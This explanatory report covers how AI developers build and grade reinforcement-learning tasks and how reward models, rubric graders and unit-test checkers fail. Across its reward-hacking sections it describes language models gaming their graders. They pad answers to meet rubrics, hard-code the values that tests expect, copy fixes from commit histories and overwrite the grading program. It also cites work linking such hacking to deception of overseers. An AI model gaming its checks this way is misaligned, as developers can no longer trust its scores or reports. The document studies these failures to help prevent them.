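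Developers can get more tasks from the same projects by adding faults to working code. Kourabi and Patel describe a method called SWE-smith, in which a program might delete a loop or swap two branches of a condition, or a language model might introduce a subtler error. A new fault becomes a usable task if it breaks at least one existing test. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many would have cost at least $4.9 million.

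According to Erdil, by 2026 models had become too good for tasks made by reusing a public project's tests. His example of such a task is raising the maximum length of a password from eight characters to sixteen. A programmer changes one number, and five or six trial inputs are enough to check the result.

Mechanize had also asked models to write a working imitation of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. In principle, a program can easily check the result by comparing it frame by frame with a correct version, because the console always produces the same images from the same game and button presses. But the comparison reveals only faults that the chosen button presses trigger, and many appear only deep into a game. Grading remains automatic, but someone has to choose inputs that cover what real players do.

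Office work rarely comes with tests. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers who design the tasks, write model solutions, and specify either a strict checker or a rubric. ChinaTalk reports that for a task such as making a good slide deck, sellers may hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric or grade sample decks.

Supervising these people is a large part of the work. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking what they produced. One researcher worried that contractors hired for their expertise might have a language model do the job instead. Sellers also revise each grader many times to stop models from cheating. They may need a second expert to attempt a task without seeing the solution, since a task that no model can solve may be impossible.

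At Mercor's average pay, $200 buys less than two hours of an expert's time and $2,000 buys 18. How much a task adds to the cost of each grade depends on how many attempts the developer runs on it. A $1,000 task used for 320 attempts costs about $3 per attempt. If it is used only twice, with 16 attempts each time, it costs about $31 per attempt, which is more than paying an expert for a 15-minute grade. Grading by hand wouldn't necessarily be cheaper overall, because the developer would still need the prompt and usually the environment. Developers also use what they buy for other purposes. They can fine-tune a model on successful attempts, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep copied websites for training future models.

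Automatic grading hasn't removed people from the process. Mercor, for example, pays its experts over $4 million a day, or roughly $1.5 billion a year, according to Dagens PS. Its gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in June 2026, so around three-quarters of revenue went to the experts if the two figures cover similar periods. The experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems that models get wrong, and then correct the models' answers. Mercor doesn't report how much of their time goes to each task.

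Sellers are also automating some of the task building. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Those salaries don't seem to include what it pays its contracted experts, so human work probably still costs it more than running models.

### From mathematics to office work

Mathematics and code were the first kinds of task, and by early 2026 they were still the most plentiful. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought mathematics "might be shrinking". A founder said mathematics tasks were easy to create but did less to improve a model's other skills. Coding was still in high demand, though buyers increasingly wanted tasks that resembled a programmer's whole job, with a code editor, a project tracker and a shared repository.

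The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records or building a pivot table. One founder said AI developers concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and thought office work fit that description perfectly. Sellers have a reason to predict growth in what they sell, but the founder's explanation also fits the order in which buyers took up earlier subjects. Mathematics was easy to quantify, and code was quantifiable and valuable, so buyers may have moved on to office work once those tasks brought smaller improvements.

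Kourabi and Patel also ranked coding first for demand in January 2026, but they saw spending increase on photography, music and design. Graders in those fields usually have no correct answer to compare work against. Some of the growth in reinforcement learning therefore relies on rubrics and other human judgements rather than exact checks.

Chetan Rane, who leads product work on agents and environments at the data company Scale AI, said in February that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026). The article's headline, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, overstates this, because Rane was describing Scale's business rather than AI training as a whole. Several large AI developers had mostly stopped buying from Scale after its 2025 deal with Meta,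 so its remaining customers may not be typical. Rane also didn't say how much of the work used verifiable rewards.

Other suppliers have made similar moves. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In August, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), Mercor was looking for start-ups that had closed or been sold and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their internal records, including Slack messages, emails, recorded meetings and code. Programmers had left a public record of their work on GitHub, but most office workers have no equivalent, so a company that wants realistic office tasks has to buy private records or pay experts to invent the tasks.

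Huxiu describes a similar change in China, where developers have moved from buying labels to buying tasks, environments and checkers. Some now test whether a purchase improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

### How much developers spend

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture-capital firm, puts Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year and expects it to grow three to five times into 2026. Starting from $50 million, for example, that growth would bring it to between $150 million and $250 million. Neither source establishes what Anthropic spent, since the $1 billion was a plan under discussion and Wing's figure is an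 investor's estimate.

The suppliers' revenue is better known, but it comes from much more than environments. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annualized revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for micro1, up from $100 million eight months earlier. These figures are gross, before the companies pay their contractors, and micro1's business includes filming people doing household tasks to train robots.

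Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this estimate also has no separate figure for environments. The same task can appear in several developers' spending, because vendors can sell some data to more than one customer. According to Inc. Russia, micro1 makes a gross margin of 80% to 90% on such data.

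Even the highest estimate of Anthropic's spending on environments is small beside its spending on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion for environments would equal about 8% of a year's spending on that compute, and $250 million about 2%. Barber and Denain make a similar comparison for OpenAI, whose projected spending on research compute for 2026 was around $19 billion.

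A large AI developer could therefore double its spending on tasks without greatly changing its total costs. Finding enough good tasks to buy may be harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks that met customers' standards, and others said they had similar trouble checking work as they hired more people. If they are right, a larger budget alone would not quickly give other subjects as many ready-made checks as mathematics and code already had.

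## Learned graders under training pressure

Since learned graders can be cheap to run, the more serious worry is that once a model has trained against them for long enough, their scores stop reflecting the quality of its answers. Researchers have reproduced this failure fairly easily in controlled experiments since 2022, but how soon it came and how much harm it did depended heavily on the grader.

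### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a language model can really improve by training on a reward model's scores before those scores become misleading. The experiment needed far too many quality judgements to collect from people, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its responses, without using those gold scores in the training.

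The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose for a while, peaked and then fell.

To describe this curve, the researchers needed a measure of how far training had moved the model. They used the KL divergence from the starting model. For any one response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of that number over the trained model's responses. If d is its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

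R = d(α − β log d)

where R is zero for the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. A high α means a steep early climb, and a high β means that the proxy's faults catch up sooner. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a distance of about 4.5, with a gold score of 1.8. If β falls to 0.3, the peak moves out to 10.3 and the score rises to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a lower β but almost the same α. A better reward model was therefore useful mainly because developers could train on it for longer.

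The formula also gives a rough limit on training time. The gold score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. In these runs the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, the fitted curve would have it back at its starting value by about step 2,700. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise steadily the whole time.

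The researchers attributed most of the drop in the gold score to responses unlike any in the data used to fit the proxy. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the language model then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments. Random error in the proxy doesn't easily explain the drop, because under the simple assumptions they analysed, independent noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall.

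They also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the starting version. It had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. In theory, fitting a new reward model at intervals should do better. By their formula, k rounds add β d log k to the gold score if α and β stay the same in each round. They didn't test this, and the method involves the repeated retraining that DeepSeek gave as one of its reasons for avoiding reward models.

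A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, so the proxy did not stop being useful sooner for the larger model. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and warned that the curve might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a grader.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on preferences.

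### How a rubric becomes a score

An ordinary reward model compresses everything people like about a response into one number. Rubric grading, which breaks the judgement into smaller questions, is the main attempt to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to open-ended work in fields such as medicine.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own list of criteria. A language model decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

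r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

One of their medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. With the weights from their experiments, the rubric looks like this:

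| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 |
| Doesn't omit the risk of overcorrection when giving the full dose | 0.9 |
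| **Total** | **5.3** |

Suppose a response correctly calculates 780, explains the blood values and recommends giving the full amount without any warning, which is advice a doctor should reject. It meets the criteria for the formula, the patient's data and the base deficit, so it scores 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38. A grader might also wrongly credit the criterion about showing the calculation, even though the response never adjusts the dose, which would raise the score to 0.51.

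Gunjal and colleagues also tested a looser version, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version had the best results overall. The fixed weights were easier to interpret but hard to tune.

### What rubric training gained

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics using reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, did the grading.

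A model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than one trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating from the same grader without a rubric. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test.

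GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in training would have benefited from them again in the test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more trustworthy because each question has a correct option, but it is much smaller.

A further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

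| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the worst and best methods. A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than a plain rating made with one. The paper describes even this weakest rubric as significantly ahead, which seems inconsistent with its own table. DeepSeek had also found that language-model graders worked well when given a correct answer for comparison. Some of the apparent progress beyond verifiable tasks therefore still depends on already having a good answer.

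An experiment with a newer grader also found a gain, though a moderate one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as grader. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, while its score on WritingBench, a general writing test, fell from 4.5 to 4.1. This run was the control in a study of reward hacking, so the researchers had no particular reason to make its gain look large.

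### When the grader is too lenient

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether improvements of this kind would hold up when other models graded the responses. Three of the researchers, including Gunjal, had worked on the 2025 paper. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of two graders, once on medical prompts and once on science prompts. One grader was the same GPT-4o-mini, and the other was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses on the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not used in training.

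Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They calculated the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. The true share of wrong credits was probably higher, because a credit was not counted as wrong if even one panel member agreed with it.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
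|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel judged about two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new credits in medicine to be wrong, although it had seemed a tolerable grader of the untrained model's responses. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they sample the responses a model happens to write, while reinforcement learning favours those that score well, including by mistake. A small difference in ordinary accuracy, such as the nine-point gap between the two graders' agreement rates in medicine, can therefore matter a great deal.

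On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the medical model trained against GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score was still improving at the end of the run. When the researchers trained 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models against GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong credits rose by about 25 percentage points in each case, much as it had for the smaller model. Like Gao and colleagues, they found no sign that a larger model exploits the same grader more.

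They sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause, using GPT-5.4 to describe each one. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response left unsaid. The other 29% involved loose matching, such as accepting a related idea in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

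### How the failure develops

Changes in the gap between two graders' scores during training are more informative about hacking than the gap itself, which may only reflect a difference in strictness. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in *Rubric Dropout*, training Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps they tested the model on prompts from a different benchmark and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the responses. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token, too much to use on every training attempt.

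In the medical run with the largest model, the two scores rose together at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. Sonnet's score fell much further in science, dropping 21.5 points from its peak. The reward on the training prompts still averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps, so the training record alone did not reveal the decline.

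Late in training, the responses had deteriorated into mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response ran until it hit the length limit.

If Sonnet were just the stricter grader, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't turn downwards while the other curve rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that grew as the responses changed could produce this pattern, but the empty lists make that less likely. The simpler reading is that the over-optimisation curve from 2022 also applies to rubric graders.

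These two studies still leave the cause of any particular failure uncertain, because nobody knows all of a real grader's faults. Wang and colleagues solved this by planting the faults themselves. In their testbed, called CHERRL, the training score was

score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score came from a normal rubric grader. The bonus was 1 if the response had an irrelevant feature chosen by the researchers, and 0 if it didn't. They tried four features: certain words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. The bonus was generous, given that they counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

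Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which the model began to exploit the planted fault:

| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed format | 301 | No hacking |

Within each dataset, the model began to exploit a feature sooner if that feature tended to occur in successful responses early in training. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. The researchers think the two runs without hacking might have needed more time, because the rewarded behaviour was rare in those tasks. A developer who inspected the self-praise runs at step 400 could easily have concluded that the grader was sound.

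The harm also varied, and reward hacking did not always leave the model worse than before training. Self-praise lowered the HealthBench score to 36.1, from 42.8 before training. The run that rewarded certain words reached 44.4, a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 points with the clean score.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad response if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where the grader had held up fairly well. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when comparing responses with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing them without it.

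After training, the model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness, all on seven-point scales.

The researchers traced this to what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 500 prompts, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that a response could satisfy by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be false, bloated or irrelevant. As training went on, responses grew longer and made more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not test whether training on rebalanced rubrics fixed the problem.

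An earlier result suggests that rebalancing would not be easy. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that warn against specific errors, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspected that the language model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting which errors would matter.

Language models also made the comparisons without a rubric, and they could have biases of their own. But such graders are known to favor long answers, and here they favored the shorter ones.

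### What reduced the problem

A stronger grader helped most consistently. In medicine, training with GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. But a stronger grader still follows an incomplete rubric, and even in science the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

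Using stronger graders may not bring much further improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a grader, and it agreed with the panel on about 93% of criteria, barely more than GPT-OSS-120B did. Their graders were also far more capable than the small models they trained. A developer training its best model has no better model to grade it with, although it can give the grader advantages such as a reference answer or more time to think.

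It is also unclear whether a strong grader prevents the failure or only postpones it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of wrong credits stayed flat through five passes over the data, which suggests that it prevents the failure. But the 2022 formula and the faults that appear late in CHERRL suggest postponement, and only longer runs could settle the question.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead. At each step they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every attempt at a prompt so that the scores remained comparable. Tidy bullet points may satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, but they earn nothing on the steps that leave that criterion out, while a response that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain. The method requires no extra grading because the grader already marks the full list in one pass.

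Ignoring half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. It didn't raise the peaks much, but it slowed the decline that followed. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none.

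The smaller gains may be noise, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. They report that ignoring half of the criteria raised its score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but it scored only 23.1% when they ran the same setting again. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, partly because ignoring 30% of the criteria produced almost as large a gain.

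Developers can also try to stop training at the right moment. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a test that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric and let it write responses, then measure how much less probable the same responses are when the rubric is hidden. As the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted, the difference shrinks. In their four main runs, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking, and its best version located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Both tools can keep a developer from wasting compute or releasing a damaged model, but neither makes the grader reliable enough for further training.

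### A difference of degree

Almost every measure of quality in these experiments comes from another model. Gao and colleagues did this by design, so they could not study the gap between the gold score and what people wanted. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used has better support, since it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another in comparable tests. CHERRL provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect because the researchers knew which fault they had planted, but a real grader's faults may be smaller and harder to find.

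More importantly, none of these experiments trained one model with an exact checker and another with a learned grader on the same tasks. StepFun's comparison came closer, but its learned verifier only had to recognise a known answer. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems with known answers, one using an answer matcher and the other using a grader that can't see the answers, and count each copy's correct solutions over several thousand steps.

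The evidence so far supports a difference in degree between learned graders and programmatic checkers. Depending on the grader, between 15% and 75% of new credits were wrong, and the better grader made fewer of the same kinds of mistake. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checker also fits into the rubric formula, as a single criterion that a program decides. Unit tests and answer matchers make errors too, and a set of tests can be as incomplete as a rubric.

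A unit test runs the code, so confident comments and neat headings can't change the result. A learned grader has to read the response, so its verdict can shift with wording, length or layout, and a better language model may never fully remove that weakness. Many of the shortcuts in these experiments depended on it. Replacing the grader with a program would remove those shortcuts, but the program wouldn't check requirements that nobody had written into the test.

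A difference in degree could still be large enough to explain why developers favored verifiable rewards. The rubric runs with GPT-4o-mini peaked after 200 to 240 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps and saw large gains. The models, tasks and batch sizes differed too much for the step counts to measure the advantage of exact checks. But a developer who wants to use far more compute on reinforcement learning needs a reward that remains useful for thousands of steps, and the cheap learned graders in these experiments did not remain useful that long.

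## How exact checkers fail

Exact checkers can also score work wrongly, and a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, so Karpathy's description of these rewards as "non-gameable" is too strong. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that a program's verdict is objective but narrow, since it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They note that people often assume RLVR resists hacking because the verdict is objective. The harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it.

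### Accepting wrong work and rejecting right work

A checker makes a false positive when it accepts wrong work and a false negative when it rejects right work.

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. If the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a matcher that compares characters gives a correct solution no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based matchers accepted were right, but the matchers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on a checker's settings: when researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

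Matchers sometimes accept wrong answers too. One of those configurations accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a small relative error.

Tests for short programming exercises more often err by accepting incorrect programs. If the tests for a Fibonacci function check only fib(0), fib(1) and fib(10), a program can pass by returning 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs, even if it returns wrong values for all others. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Tests for larger repositories have the same weakness. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker that could keep revising its work found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

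Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can make a checker reject correct ones. In the same study, language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of the time these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other learned verifiers do much better. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found them more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but easier to hack once training began. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward from a fine-tuned verifier in that study diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. StepFun's favourable comparison of a learned verifier with a rule-based one lasted 450 steps. The two setups differ, so the step counts aren't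 exactly comparable, but a comparison of that length could end before reward and accuracy diverge.

### How models cheat tests

Douglas told Patel that models hard-code the values a unit test expects if they can work out what it checks, for example by finding the test in cached Python files.

Agents have more opportunities to cheat than models that only write an answer, because they can look around the environment. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One researcher said a model might search for a published solution or look up later versions of the repository, where the bug is already fixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that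 some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories.

An agent that can edit files may also be able to replace the test. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments in which models could overwrite the program that graded them. In one, models learned to hack the grader in two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone. In the other, Phi-4-mini, a small model, was hacking the grader 99.9% of the time by the end and solving 1.2% of the problems.

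A model can also cheat without tampering with the checker if the checker works as designed but tests the wrong thing. In one logic benchmark, the task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave those examples the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of inferring the rule. One model did this on 74% of the hard tasks.

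A faulty checker may do more than reduce accuracy, because a model that learns to hack it may also misbehave outside that task. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, linked hacking in production training to wider misbehaviour. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evidence that models can progress from apparently harmless shortcuts to deception and to gaming the people or systems that oversee them.

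Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the year before their early-2026 interviews. Their interviewees still ranked it as their top concern, which suggests that task builders had to keep guarding against it.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Developers don't publish audits of their private training tasks, but OpenAI has audited two public benchmarks. Like SWE-rebench, both consist of tasks made from real changes to software projects and checked by the projects' own tests. The benchmarks are for evaluation, and their makers may have reviewed them more carefully than a developer reviews thousands of training tasks.

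OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on details of the solution that the description didn't require. One problem involves adding support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which is in the original programmer's solution but not in the description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem check fixes for three bugs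 in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one.

OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so these shares don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The selection also made overly strict tests easier to find than lenient ones, because models are less likely to keep failing a problem with a lenient test.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a better estimate of how many tasks are broken in the newer SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

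This audit also found tests that were too lenient. The engineers judged low coverage, which lets incomplete work pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. This is the main weakness of GitHub as an easy source of coding tasks.

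In training, a test that no attempt can pass only wastes compute, but one that a model can pass by guessing or remembering an unstated detail is worse because it reinforces the guess. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from a project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the problem description left it out.

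### When errors only slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why RLVR works despite error rates like these. It treats each problem as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. The options are the few approaches a language model tends to take, some right and some wrong, and GRPO is the rule that shifts probability between them.

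The important quantity is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin flip has a J of 0. In the simplest version of the model, the probability p of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

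where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer. If it is below zero, they take over.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 30 are right. The table works through a checker on each side of the threshold, using error rates that Rad and colleagues tested:

| | J above zero | J below zero |
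|---|---:|---:|
| Right attempts accepted | 27 of 30 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Wrong attempts accepted | 14 of 70 (20%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| J | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Average advantage of a right attempt | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Average advantage of a wrong attempt | −0.43 | +0.06 |

When J is 0.7, about a third of the rewards (14 of 41) go to wrong attempts, but the update still favours right attempts because they are more likely to be rewarded. The model gets worse when J is −0.1, even though the average reward is higher.

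Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. It solved 20.8% after training with correct verdicts, and 18.6% and 0.16% after training with the two checkers in the table. When J was zero, its score barely changed, ending at 13.4%.

Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, even with J fixed at 0.3. A checker that rejected 70% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones led to 16.0% accuracy, while one that accepted every right answer and 70% of wrong ones led to 14.6%. The formula suggests this is because the strict checker gives few rewards at the starting accuracy, which makes σ small and J/σ about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the lenient checker. Rad and colleagues instead cite their predictions for very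 long training, but those favour the lenient checker.

They summarise the theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change its final result as long as J is positive. A J of 0.5, for example, would roughly double the number of steps needed. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Other results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

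### Errors that a model can repeat

Rad and colleagues assigned errors at random, so no wrong answer was more likely to be rewarded than any other. But real checkers repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained two small models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can solve exactly, and planted a different error in the checker in each run.

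Random checker errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts. A checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark had the same effect, because the models soon stopped using the mark.

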